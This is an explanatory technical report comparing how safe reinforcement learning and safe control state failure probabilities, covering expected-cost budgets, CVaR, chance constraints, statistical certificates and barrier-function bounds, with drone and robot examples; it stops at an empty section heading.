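# Comparing probabilistic safety guarantees in safe reinforcement learning and safe control

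## Safe reinforcement learning, safe control and the probability of failure

Safe reinforcement learning and safe control both study how to make a machine do its task without entering states its designers have ruled out, when chance partly governs what happens to it. The machine may be a drone, a walking robot, a car or a heating system. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and safe RL adds requirements about what must not happen along the way. Control theory is the older, mathematical study of feedback, in which a device repeatedly measures the state of a system, computes a correction and applies it. Safe control is the part of control theory about keeping the state within limits.

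Because outcomes depend partly on chance, researchers in either field can seldom guarantee that a violation will never happen, so they state a probability instead. A figure such as "1% unsafe" can mean different things, depending on whether it is the share of test runs that failed, a result proved about a mathematical model, or a statistical estimate that adds a margin for chance to the observed failures.

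### A drone in gusty wind

Take a drone that must stay at least one metre above the ground for 200 time steps in gusty wind. Its *state* xₜ at step t is the set of numbers that matter for what happens next, here its height and vertical speed. The *action* uₜ is the thrust of its rotors, and the *disturbance* wₜ is the gust that hits it during that step. The dynamics, a function f, combine all of these into the next state:

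xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

Control engineers write the problem this way. RL researchers usually write it as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. The function f and the distribution of the gusts together determine those probabilities, so the two forms are equivalent, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) points out.

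The *policy*, called a controller in control engineering, is the rule that chooses the thrust from the current state. The *closed loop* is the drone and its policy running together, along with a *safety filter* if the designers add one. A safety filter is a component that changes proposed actions it classifies as unsafe. The *safe set* contains every state with a height of at least one metre, and the *horizon* H is 200 steps. An *episode* is one run from a start state to the horizon, also called a *rollout* when someone samples it for training or testing.

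A system that is in the safe set now may leave it at the next step. A drone falling fast at 1.05 metres satisfies the height limit, but its rotors cannot produce enough thrust to keep it from breaking that limit. Control theorists therefore look for an invariant set, a region within the limits where the policy can keep the state indefinitely.

### The failure probability and what is random in it

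The *failure probability* p is the true probability that an episode leaves the safe set at least once within H steps:

p = P(xₜ lies outside the safe set for at least one t from 0 to H)

An episode in which the drone dips to 0.9 metres at step 40 and recovers counts as a failure, just as a crash does. Five such dips in one episode still count as one failure.

Three things vary from one episode to the next: the drone's starting state, the gusts, and any randomness in the policy itself, since many RL policies draw their actions from a distribution. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) write X for the starting condition and Z for all the other randomness in agent and environment, and let c(X, Z) equal 1 if the episode fails and 0 if it does not. Then p is the expected value of c(X, Z). Equivalently, p is the sum of the probabilities of all the unsafe trajectories.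 The probability of a single trajectory is the probability of its start state multiplied by the probabilities of all its transitions, as in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026).

The treatment of the start state can change whether a system counts as safe. Suppose the drone begins very close to the one-metre limit in 1% of episodes, fails in half of those, and never fails otherwise. Then p is 0.005 averaged over all starts, but 0.5 from the bad starts. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of safety that requires the probability limit to hold from every start in the safe set. This drone would therefore fail a 1% limit under that definition but pass it under Uesato's.

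The failure probability p also depends on the horizon, and can only stay the same or grow over more steps. Mestres and colleagues note that if the disturbance has no upper limit, as with a bell-shaped distribution of gusts, the state will eventually leave the safe set with probability 1. For such a system, a failure probability therefore has no definite meaning unless the horizon is stated.

Training adds another source of chance that p does not include. Running an RL algorithm with a different random seed produces a different policy with its own p, and these values can differ widely. In a tracking task in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the worst of ten trained models was safe in 0% of episodes for two learners that penalized violations, and in 100% of test episodes for the paper's own method, which enforces safety at every step. An average over the ten seeds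 may not match the safety of any single policy that could be deployed.

### What the two traditions deliver

Safe RL usually produces a trained policy and a record of how it behaved. The algorithm receives a reward for progress on the task and a cost for unsafe behaviour. Over many simulated episodes, it adjusts the policy to increase the reward while limiting the cost, most often by keeping the expected total cost within a set limit. It needs a simulator or a robot on which to try actions, but no equations of motion. However, in their overview of method families, Schoellig and colleagues list "none intrinsic" under closed-loop guarantees for model-free RL, which learns without building a model of the dynamics.

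In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train a simulated humanoid robot to walk while keeping its base at least 0.67 metres up, its tilt within limits and its weight over its feet. Episodes last ten seconds, or 500 decisions of the policy. Over five training seeds, the share of episodes with at least one violation was substantially lower than for a standard RL algorithm trained on the same task objective without the constraint. They also prove a theorem that limits, with high probability, how far the policy can stray from its constraint during training. But they acknowledge that their experiments do not meet some of the theorem's conditions, including the number of rollouts per update, and that its guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed, so the evidence for this robot's safety is the measured share of episodes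 with violations.

Safe control starts with a model of the system. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, describe control as traditionally model-driven, with guarantees for known operating conditions, and RL as data-driven, adaptable to new settings at the expense of such guarantees. Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, gave an early and influential treatment of systems with randomness. They observe that in a deterministic system a given starting state either leads to the forbidden region or does not, whereas in a random system it has a probability of staying safe over a finite horizon. Their running example is a building in which only one room's heater can be on at a time and random disturbances affect the temperatures. They use the equations for heat loss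 and the distribution of the disturbances to compute the switching rule most likely to keep every room in its range, along with the probability of success from each starting state.

That calculation uses no data from test flights or from a test winter in the building, so its result is only as accurate as the equations. If the real building loses heat faster than the coefficients imply, the computed probability does not apply to it.

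Learning-based control mixes the two. One approach learns the dynamics from data, tracks the learned model's uncertainty, and leaves a margin for it when choosing actions. Another puts a safety filter around an RL policy. Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate this on a cart that must swing up a pole without leaving a permitted stretch of track. The filter corrected the learner's actions throughout training, and the learner respected the limits and reached high rewards in fewer trials than an unfiltered one. A third approach builds control-theoretic bounds into the learning problem itself. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with the "K-step exit probability", which is p with K in place of H. It bounds this probability with a *barrier function*, a function of the state whose value shows whether the state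 is safe and whose expected change a designer can bound. Whether a method is labelled RL or control is therefore a poor guide to the kind of number it provides.

### Estimate, bound and certificate

An *estimate* is the simplest of these numbers. It is k/n, where n is the number of closed-loop episodes run and k is the number that fail. If the drone fails in 3 of 1,000 rollouts, the estimate of p is 0.003. Another 1,000 rollouts might give 0.001 or 0.006, and the estimate alone does not bound its error. Estimates of zero are especially misleading. Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 1,000 rollouts would show no falls 99 times out of 100, giving an estimate of zero.

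The rollouts also have to come from the distribution that defines p. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes estimating the failure probability, which matters for acceptance and certification, from finding any failure and from finding the most likely one. A tester looking for failures deliberately chooses severe gusts, so 50% of the rollouts can fail even for a drone whose p is one in a million.

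A *bound from a model* is an upper limit on p that is proved from assumptions about the dynamics and the disturbance. One common method uses the *per-step risk*, the probability of violating a condition in a single step. If this risk is at most δ from every safe state, the drone survives all H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴴ. To guarantee in this way that p is at most 0.01 over 200 steps, the designer must show that the per-step risk is at most about 0.00005, or one in 20,000. The bound is certain to hold if the assumptions are true, though the true p may be far below it.

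A *certificate* is a statement that p is at most some *risk level* ε, together with the assumptions and the confidence under which it holds. A proof from a fully specified model can supply a certificate without a confidence figure, but a certificate based on test data needs one because the data are random. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) use simulated test data. They run a finished policy, from any source, n times in a simulator and compute an upper limit on its failure probability that may be wrong in at most a chosen share of cases. Their method needs no equations for the robot, but it does require that the rollouts be independent draws from one distribution and that the simulator reproduce exactly the randomness the robot will meet.

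Such a certificate contains one probability inside another:

P over test data ( p ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − β

The risk level ε accounts for randomness in a future flight, which comes from the starting state, the gusts and the policy's own choices. The *confidence* 1 − β accounts for the chance that the n test rollouts had unusually few failures. For the drone, 3 failures in 1,000 rollouts are enough to certify ε = 0.01 at 95% confidence, because a drone with p = 0.01 would have three or fewer failures in only about one campaign in a hundred. Further rollouts don't change p, but if the drone keeps doing well, they let the testers claim a smaller ε, or the same ε with more confidence.

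The 95% is a property of the testing procedure, but people easily misread it as the probability that this drone is safe. If a workshop tests a hundred drones that all have p above 0.01, it should expect up to five to pass, each with a false certificate. Both probabilities also assume that the simulator is accurate. If its gusts are gentler than real ones, more rollouts only raise confidence in a claim about the simulated wind.

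The 2025 paper by Mestres and colleagues reports all of these numbers for one experiment. A simulated four-legged robot walks down a corridor for 20 steps while random pushes drive it sideways, and a safety filter limits the per-step risk to 0.1. The probability of staying in the corridor is then at least 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so the probability of failure, p, is at most 0.88. For filters that rely on a known mean or variance of the pushes, this bound holds without a confidence level. Other filters have only samples of the pushes, 113 in one case and 3,252 in another, and for these the bound holds with confidence 0.8. The researchers ran 400 trajectories with each method, and the share that failed was always far below 0.88.

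These figures do not contradict one another. The researchers attribute the gap to the filters' incomplete information about the pushes, approximations in the proofs, and reasoning one step at a time. The theorem also covers every starting point in the corridor, including those beside the wall, whereas all the simulated runs began in the middle. Still, an upper bound of 0.88 would not help anyone decide whether to use the robot, and the low simulated failure rate is not guaranteed.

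### Symbols

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| p | True probability that an episode leaves the safe set at least once within H steps | Unknown |
| H | Horizon, in steps | 200 |
| ε | Risk level: the largest failure probability that a guarantee accepts | 0.01 |
| δ | Per-step risk: the probability of violating a condition in a single step | 0.00005 |
| 1 − β | Confidence: the probability, over the random test data, that a certificate is correct | 0.95 |
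| n | Number of test rollouts | 1,000 |
| k | Number of those rollouts that fail | 3 |

The literature has no standard notation, and δ is the least consistent symbol. In the 2025 paper by Mestres and colleagues, as in this report, δ is the risk per step. In the 2026 paper by Mestres and colleagues, it is the failure probability allowed for a whole episode, which is ε in the table. Vincent and colleagues use δ for the probability that the certificate is wrong, or β. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, δ is the confidence itself, so a δ of 0.05 would mean only 5% confidence. The horizon is written as N, T or K as well as H. Even p can be confusing, because Brunke and colleagues use it for the probability that a constraint holds, so a value near 1 is good.

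## What different safety guarantees promise

A certificate limits the failure probability p, but most safe-RL algorithms limit some other quantity, such as the average number of unsafe steps in an episode. Five kinds of requirement are common, and a policy can meet one easily while failing another on every run. Two results are therefore comparable only if they concern the same requirement or if one can be validly converted into the terms of the other.

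### Five requirements

Safe RL most often uses an *expected-cost budget*. The designer gives each step a cost, commonly 1 when the state is outside the safe set and 0 otherwise, and C is the total cost of an episode. The policy must keep the average within a budget d:

E[C] ≤ d

Maximizing reward under such a limit is a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). A budget suits quantities that accumulate, such as fuel and total exposure (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026, *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). It suits collisions less well, because a policy can commit violations in every episode and still satisfy a CMDP constraint, as long as the total stays below the threshold (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023, *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*).

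A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a violation. The per-step form requires that, from every safe state, the probability of leaving the safe set at the next step be at most δ. The whole-episode form requires that p be at most ε.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average total cost over a chosen fraction of the worst episodes, here the worst 10%. A CVaR constraint requires that average to be at most d. Under a *zero-violation requirement*, p must be 0.

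Which of two drones looks safer can depend on the guarantee used. Two imaginary drones each fly episodes of 1,000 steps with a budget of 25 violating steps. The first has no violations in 90% of episodes and 100 violating steps in each of the rest, an example from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026). The second has exactly ten violating steps in every episode. Both have a mean cost of 10, well within budget. The first drone's CVaR is 100, four times the budget, while the second's is 10. But the second drone has violations in every episode, so its failure probability is 1, compared with 0.1 for the first.

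Which drone is safer depends on how violations cause harm. The second is preferable if a violation means overheating a motor, where damage builds up over time, but the first is preferable if a violation means hitting a person.

### From unsafe steps to failed episodes

With a 0/1 cost, an episode that fails contains at least one violating step and at most H of them. Averaging over all episodes gives a bound in each direction:

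E[C] / H ≤ p ≤ E[C]

The upper bound is useful only when the expected cost is below 1. A budget of 25 steps in 1,000, which is common in safe-RL benchmarks, gives p ≤ 25, which is true of any probability. The lower bound implies that a policy whose expected cost equals this budget fails in at least 2.5% of episodes.

Papers sometimes report the share of steps in violation instead. In 1,000-step episodes, a 1% rate means an average of ten violating steps per episode. That leaves p anywhere from 1% to 100%, and finding it requires counting the failed episodes. It is 1% if one episode in a hundred spends all its time outside the safe set, and 100% if every episode spends ten steps there.

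If the cost is a physical quantity, such as the energy lost in a collision, a small mean does not imply that p is small without further assumptions. A policy could have a slight collision in every episode and still have a very low average cost.

A per-step chance constraint bounds p, since the probability of surviving all H steps is at least (1 − δ)ᴴ. This bound requires the per-step limit to hold from every safe state the system might reach, but the steps need not be independent.

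A weaker guarantee ensures only that at most a share δ of episodes is outside the safe set at each time t. The valid bound then comes from adding the risks at each step, which gives p ≤ Hδ. For example, if a drone drops below its minimum height at one random step in every 100-step episode, only 1% of episodes are in violation at any given step. Multiplying the probabilities of staying safe at each step would wrongly imply that at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of episodes have no violation. The additive bound is 1, which is consistent with every episode containing a violation.

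The number of steps also depends on how often the policy acts. In the 2026 paper by Mestres and colleagues, a ten-second episode has 500 steps for the humanoid but 1,000 for a small drone, whose policy acts twice as often. A per-step risk of 0.0001 would limit p to 4.9% for the humanoid and 9.5% for the drone.

CVaR bounds the failure probability p only when the CVaR is very small. If the worst tenth of episodes averages less than one violating step per episode, some episodes in that tenth have none. All the failures therefore lie within that tenth, and p is at most a tenth of the CVaR. A CVaR budget of 25 violating steps can be met even if every episode fails.

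The table compares typical settings for 1,000-step episodes with a 0/1 cost, and gives the settings that would guarantee p ≤ 0.01.

| Requirement | Typical setting | What it implies for p | Setting that guarantees p ≤ 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost budget | d = 25 | Nothing | d = 0.01 |
| Per-step chance constraint, from every safe state | δ = 0.01 | p ≤ 0.99996 | δ = 0.00001 |
| Whole-episode chance constraint | ε = 0.01 | p ≤ 0.01 | ε = 0.01 |
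| CVaR of the worst 10% | d = 25 | Nothing | d = 0.1 |
| Zero violations | None needed | p = 0 | Always |

An expected-cost budget would have to shrink by a factor of 2,500 before it guaranteed a 1% failure probability.

### What the average hides in practice

The bounds don't show how badly trained policies behave in their worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming measured this in Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robots that must avoid hazards or obey speed limits. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with a cost budget of 25, and averaged the costs of the ten worst episodes. They tested nine combinations of five standard algorithms and three navigation tasks, with one to four training runs for each combination.

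In all nine combinations, the worst-10% cost exceeded the budget, by a factor of 4.4 to 18.2. On the easiest task, in which a simple robot moves to a series of goals among hazards, three algorithms earned similar rewards, with mean costs of 47 to 52 and worst-10% costs of 110 to 134. Only one combination, which used constrained policy optimization (CPO), met the budget on average. Its mean cost was 19, its worst-10% cost was 139, and its reward was about a ninth of the others'. These results are evidence that standard algorithms often miss the budget they train for, and that meeting it on average does not keep the worst episodes within it.

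The researchers then tried four stronger kinds of constraint. One added the remaining budget to the state so that the policy could depend on it. Another used a network to predict the whole distribution of future cost and penalized the upper tail of that distribution. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero while the worst-10% cost stayed above about 130.

The results were different for locomotion tasks, where simulated bodies run under a speed limit and each step above the limit adds 1 to the cost. The researchers' method kept the worst-10% cost within budget in every training run on three of the four tasks, and in four of five runs on the last. Two standard algorithms also sometimes succeeded when the researchers trained them for a mean cost of 5 or 10 instead of 25, but they tried this with only one training run per setting.

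Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. For one running robot, their method earned high reward and stayed within budget in all 200 test episodes. On a navigation task with buttons to press, only 7% of its test episodes were both within budget and high in reward. The explanation is plausible but unproven. At least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task and none did on any navigation task, but the two kinds of task differ in many ways besides how often safe, rewarding episodes occur. Each CVaR figure is also based on just ten episodes per policy.

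Even these good results do not establish that the failure probability is low. On the four-legged Ant, all three policies trained with the new method were safe by the CVaR criterion, yet at least one must have broken the speed limit in most of its test runs. The method's mean cost and worst-10% cost were both 0.9, and the two can be equal only if the violations are spread evenly over the episodes.

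The share of episodes within budget cannot replace CVaR either. In one test, a policy facing one hazard kept 90% of its episodes within budget and had a worst-10% cost of 41, while a policy facing two hazards kept 94% within budget but had a worst-10% cost of 116.

### Training a policy for a probability

Because p ≤ E[C], a policy that meets a CMDP budget of ε has a failure probability of at most ε. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues used this approach in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) because they saw no straightforward way to optimize a policy under a probability constraint directly. Their guarantee covers a whole episode or, for a task that never ends, a chosen horizon.

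Chen and colleagues write the same condition in terms of the average share of steps spent in the safe set, which must be at least 1 − ε/H. For ε = 0.01 and episodes of H = 1,000 steps, the share must be at least 99.999%, which allows an average of one violating step per 100 episodes.

The implication holds in one direction only. A drone that fails in 1% of its episodes and spends 20 steps outside the safe set each time satisfies p ≤ 0.01. But its expected cost is 0.2, twenty times the rescaled budget, so the CMDP would reject it. The CMDP may therefore settle for a policy with less reward than the best one that satisfies the chance constraint. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on this loss:

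0 ≤ R(chance constraint) − R(rescaled budget) ≤ λε(H − 1)/H

Here R is the best achievable reward under each constraint. The multiplier λ measures roughly how fast the reward would rise if the designer loosened the required share of safe steps, so it is large when safety is hard to achieve. The proof assumes that the policy class can represent any policy. For long horizons the loss is at most about λε, but λ depends on ε, so a stricter risk level does not always reduce the loss proportionally.

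A policy can also be trained on the probability directly. Chen and colleagues derive a formula for its gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make a safe episode more likely. However, Mestres and colleagues (2026) report that training their robots on the whole-episode constraint tended to stall. They suspect that the signal is too sparse, since each episode is only labeled safe or unsafe. They returned to a cost for every step, which is 1 − ε/H in an unsafe state and −ε/H in a safe one, with a small adjustment to discourage states near the boundary. If the expected sum of these costs over an episode is zero or less, then p ≤ ε.

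Discounting weakens that conclusion. RL algorithms usually multiply the reward or cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, because this makes learning more stable. Late violations then count for very little. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 has less than 1% of the weight of one at the start. Mestres and colleagues prove that the discounted constraint guarantees only

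p ≤ ε κ(γ), where κ(γ) = (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻⁽ᴴ⁻¹⁾) / H

The factor κ corrects for the missing weight. It equals 1 without discounting and otherwise grows quickly with the horizon. For the humanoid, with γ = 0.99, 500 steps and ε = 0.1, κ is about 30 and the theorem gives p ≤ 3. For the drone, with 1,000 steps and ε = 0.05, it gives p ≤ 115. At the settings the researchers used, both bounds are above 1, so they don't limit the probability p.

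The designer can repair the bound by raising γ to 0.9998, which would lower the humanoid's limit to about 0.105. Alternatively, the designer can keep γ = 0.99 and divide the allowance ε/H by κ, as Mestres and colleagues propose. This makes the constraint about 30 times stricter. The implementation has a further gap because it estimates the constraint from stretches of 24 to 32 steps instead of whole episodes.

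Discounting can also enter through the definition of survival. Milosevic and colleagues treat each violation as a chance that the episode ends there, and require the policy to survive until a random stopping time with at least a stated probability. With γ = 0.99, the stopping time averages 99 steps. A robot that always fails at step 500 would still survive to its stopping time in 99.3% of cases, although its failure probability over 1,000 steps is 1. They describe their constraint as an average over horizons, not as safety at every step. They also show that this kind of survival probability does not generally limit expected cost, which can grow without limit while survival stays fixed, even in a system with two states and two actions.

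### Long horizons and the survival rate

Designers may want a delivery drone or a heating system to remain safe indefinitely. Unbounded noise rules this out, because there is always a small probability of, for example, a gust too strong for the drone's rotors. Suppose that in a confined airspace this probability is at least one in a million per step. The chance of surviving t steps is then at most 0.999999ᵗ, which is 37% after a million steps and about 0.005% after ten million. The chance of survival approaches zero as t grows, for every policy and start state.

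The probability of staying safe forever is therefore useless for comparing such policies, as Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) observe in *EigenSafe*. They instead ask how fast the survival probability falls.

A coarse model of a badly controlled drone shows how this works. The drone has two safe height bands. From the upper band it stays there with probability 0.95 and sinks to the lower band with probability 0.05. From the lower band it climbs back with probability 0.40, stays with probability 0.49 and breaks the height limit with probability 0.11. Let U(t) and L(t) be the probabilities of surviving t steps from the upper and lower bands. To survive t + 1 steps the drone must make one safe move and then survive t more, so

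U(t + 1) = 0.95 U(t) + 0.05 L(t)

L(t + 1) = 0.40 U(t) + 0.49 L(t)

At t = 0 both are 1. Within a few steps L settles at 0.8 times U, and from then on each further step multiplies both by 0.99. This factor is the *dominant eigenvalue* of the table of safe transition probabilities, here written Λ. It is the long-run survival rate per step. The values 1 and 0.8 form the matching *eigenfunction* φ, which ranks the states by safety. For large t, in general,

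survival probability from x ≈ a φ(x) Λᵗ

where a is a constant. Over 200 steps the drone survives with probability 0.136 from the upper band and 0.109 from the lower.

A per-step chance constraint gives a much weaker guarantee for the same drone. The largest one-step risk from any safe state is 0.11, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 200 steps is only 0.89²⁰⁰, which is less than one in ten billion. This bound is valid, but it is calculated as if the drone were always in the lower band, where it spends little time. The eigenvalue accounts for how often the drone visits each band.

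The approximation requires, in essence, that the system can reach any safe state from any other before it fails, and that Λ is clearly larger than the other eigenvalues. It describes long-run behavior, so p over a short horizon still depends on the start state. A survival probability of 99% over 1,000 steps requires a Λ of about 0.99999, so small errors in estimating Λ matter a great deal.

Real robots have too many states for such a table. Jang and colleagues trained a neural network on recorded moves so that its expected value after one step equals Λ times its current value, and estimated Λ at the same time. They used the network to choose actions for a robot arm that had learned from human demonstrations to pour a bowl of almonds into a pan. At each moment the arm's policy proposed 50 actions, and the arm took the one with the tenth-highest safety score. In 20 trials per setting, this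 was safer and succeeded more often than the unfiltered policy. Taking the top-scoring action worked less well, which the researchers attribute to unreliable scores for actions unlike any in the recorded data. They also warn that the method can overestimate safety while the policy is still changing. These experiments support using φ to rank actions but do not test whether the learned Λ predicts p accurately.

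*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) makes the survival rate an explicit goal of learning. It splits the action between two controllers. An emergency controller maximizes Λ, assuming the regular controller picks the worst possible action, and the regular controller then minimizes running costs. The paper proves that the emergency controller's learning converges to the best achievable rate when the number of states is finite.

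Their analysis also shows that if every safe state has an emergency action that keeps the next state safe whatever the regular controller does, the best Λ is exactly 1, and the policy that learning approaches in the limit never leaves the safe set. Lin and colleagues limit this guarantee to that exact policy, so it does not cover exploratory actions during training or a policy from a finite training run. The condition cannot hold when the noise is unbounded, because then no action is certain to keep the next state safe.

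### Safe at the end or safe throughout

A trained policy can have a low failure probability even if the robot crashed thousands of times while learning it. Those crashes use only computing time in a simulator, but they cause damage on a physical robot. According to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), most CMDP algorithms guarantee safety only at convergence and may violate their constraints before then.

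Their own algorithm comes with a guarantee for the whole learning process. With a chosen probability, every policy that it runs, from the first episode to the last, has an expected cost within the budget:

P ( E[C] ≤ d for the policy of every episode ) ≥ 1 − β

The outer probability is a confidence in the sense used for certificates. It accounts for the chance that misleading data or an unlucky draw of models leads the algorithm to accept an unsafe policy.

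The algorithm starts from a rough model of the dynamics and draws many candidate versions of the true dynamics from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. With enough candidates, one is very likely to be close to the truth. Before each episode, the algorithm searches for the most rewarding policy that meets a slightly reduced budget under every candidate. That policy is then safe for the candidate near the truth, and the reduction in the budget covers the remaining difference. Data from each episode narrow the range of the candidates, so policies the algorithm previously had to reject can become acceptable. The algorithm also requires each policy to visit states where the model is still uncertain, until no acceptable policy would provide enough new information to be worthwhile.

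The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian, that the error of the starting model has a known bound, and that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, for every system within that bound. The user must justify these assumptions. Without the last one, there would be no safe way to begin. The reduction in the budget grows with the square of the horizon. To keep the reduction unchanged when episodes become ten times longer, the closest candidate must be 100 times more accurate, which takes far more candidates. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number can be large but say that far fewer are enough in practice.

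The guarantee limits expected cost, so the earlier conversions apply. With a budget of 25, every training episode could contain violations. If the cost is instead 0 or 1 and the budget is 0.01, each training policy has a failure probability p ≤ 0.01, but 1,000 training episodes could still include ten failures on average. Keeping the chance of any failure in those episodes below 1% would require a budget of 0.00001.

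The 2026 theorem by Mestres and colleagues on violations during training does not require a model of the dynamics. If the first policy satisfies the constraint, then with high probability every later policy exceeds it by no more than a fixed margin, which shrinks as each update uses more rollouts and less biased estimates. The risk of error adds up over the updates. The walking humanoid needed nearly 8,000 updates, so for 95% confidence over the whole run, the chance of a bad estimate in any one update would have to be about six in a million. That requirement alone is practical, because the number of rollouts needed grows only logarithmically as that chance shrinks. But the number of rollouts also grows at least in proportion to the number of policy parameters, and a neural network has many thousands of these.

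Vignola and colleagues tested their algorithm on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, with five training runs each. The algorithm kept the expected cost within its limit in every episode. A version that checked the constraint only on the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks, which suggests that checking many candidate models kept the policies safe. They also trained a small remote-controlled race car to drive round a stack of tyres. Here they replaced the Gaussian process with a set of neural networks, which the theorem does not cover, and prepared the first policy from recorded drives. Over three runs, the car's rewards improved while its measured cost stayed within the limit. That cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so the car may still have touched the tyres without exceeding the limit.

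## Bounds from barrier functions and predictive control

A designer who has equations for the drone and a distribution for the gusts can bound the failure probability p before any test flight. Calculating p exactly requires computing the chance of failure from every state at every step, which is intractable for most systems. Barrier functions and predictive control replace that calculation with a condition that a computer can check over one step or a short plan.

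### The barrier bound, step by step

Let B be a function of the state that meets four conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- B is at most γ at every start state. (Here γ is a starting value, not a discount factor.)
- From every safe state, the expected value of B after one step exceeds its present value by at most c, where c is zero or more.

For the drone, B might be close to 0 high in the air and rise towards 1 as the drone nears its minimum height or falls faster.

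To derive the bound, follow one episode and freeze B at the moment the drone first leaves the safe set. Until then B rises by at most c per step on average, and afterwards it stays constant, so its expected value after H steps is at most γ + cH. Every failed episode ends with B at 1 or more, and every other episode ends with B at 0 or more. The expected final value is therefore at least 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p), which is p. Together these give

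p ≤ γ + cH

With γ = 0.001 and c = 0.0001, the bound is 0.011 over 100 steps and 0.101 over 1,000. Over 10,000 steps it is 1.001, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Nearly all of each bound comes from c. To guarantee p ≤ 0.01 over 1,000 steps with the same γ, the designer would need c ≤ 0.000009.

The bound also depends heavily on the choice of B. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) uses the example of a point that moves along a line by a random Gaussian amount each step, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The point starts within 0.25 of the centre and must stay within 1 of it for ten steps. The obvious choice, a B that is 1 outside the safe set and 0 inside, makes γ zero but gives a bound of 5, because a point at the edge has a 50% chance of leaving at the next step, which makes c 0.5. A fourth-degree polynomial found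 by optimization gives p ≤ 0.1725, while the true p is below 0.02 even from the worst starting point.

The polynomial's bound is still loose because the formula adds c, the largest expected rise anywhere in the safe set, at every step, although the point spends most of its time far from the states where B rises fastest. Laurenti and Lahijanian show that barrier bounds of this kind are therefore not guaranteed in general to converge to the true probability. Grid-based methods do converge, but they require more computation.

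### Supermartingales and tighter bounds

When c is 0, B is a *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds its present value. A gambler's money behaves this way if no bet favours the gambler. Someone who starts with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100, because a higher chance would make their expected money exceed £1. This bound is an instance of Ville's inequality, which gives p ≤ γ for every horizon when applied to B.

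Under unbounded noise, failure is certain in the long run, so no such B exists for any γ below 1. The allowance c makes a bound possible over a finite horizon, and a process with this allowance is called a *c-martingale*. According to *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025), researchers introduced c-martingales for continuous-time systems and later extended them to discrete time.

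Robotics papers usually turn the barrier function upside down. They use a function h that is zero or more on the safe set and negative outside it, such as the distance to an obstacle, and choose actions so that the expected next value of h is at least α times its present value, with α between 0 and 1. If h can never exceed M, Ville's inequality gives

p ≤ 1 − αᴴ h(x₀)/M

where x₀ is the start state. This bound deteriorates quickly. With α = 0.99 and 200 steps, it is 0.87 even for a drone that starts at the safest possible state. It also does not apply when h has no upper limit, as with distance from an obstacle.

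Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, replace Ville's inequality with Freedman's, which uses the size of the random changes as well as their average. It requires two further facts about each step: h never falls more than s below its expected value, and its variance is at most σ². Write m for the starting margin, which is αᴴh(x₀), or h(x₀) − cH for a c-martingale. Then, with a = m/s and v = σ²H/s²,

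p ≤ (v/(a + v))ᵃ⁺ᵛ eᵃ

Suppose that h starts at 10, has a maximum of 20 and does not fall on average, and that s = 1 and σ = 1/3. Ville's bound is 0.5 for any horizon. Freedman's bound is 0.029 over 100 steps, because the total change in h has a standard deviation of only 3.3 and failure requires a fall of 10. Over 1,000 steps, the standard deviation grows to 10.5 and Freedman's bound to 0.65, so Ville's bound is tighter.

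Freedman's bound holds for any noise within the two limits, but Gaussian noise violates the first because it is unbounded. Cosner and colleagues compared the bound with 5,000 simulated trials of a simplified two-legged robot steering around an obstacle under bounded disturbances. The bound worsened gradually as the disturbances grew, whereas a worst-case analysis could only give the earliest time a violation was possible. They acknowledge that their bounds may not be tight.

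A similar argument can bound the probability of repeated violations. *Quantitative Verification of Constrained Occupation Time for Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2026) bounds the probability of visiting a chosen set at least k times within the horizon. The proof multiplies a barrier value by a fixed factor above 1 at each visit. Many visits would therefore make the value extremely large, and the probability of this shrinks exponentially with k. This bound suits the overheating motor of the previous section, for which a single violation matters little.

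### Neural certificates

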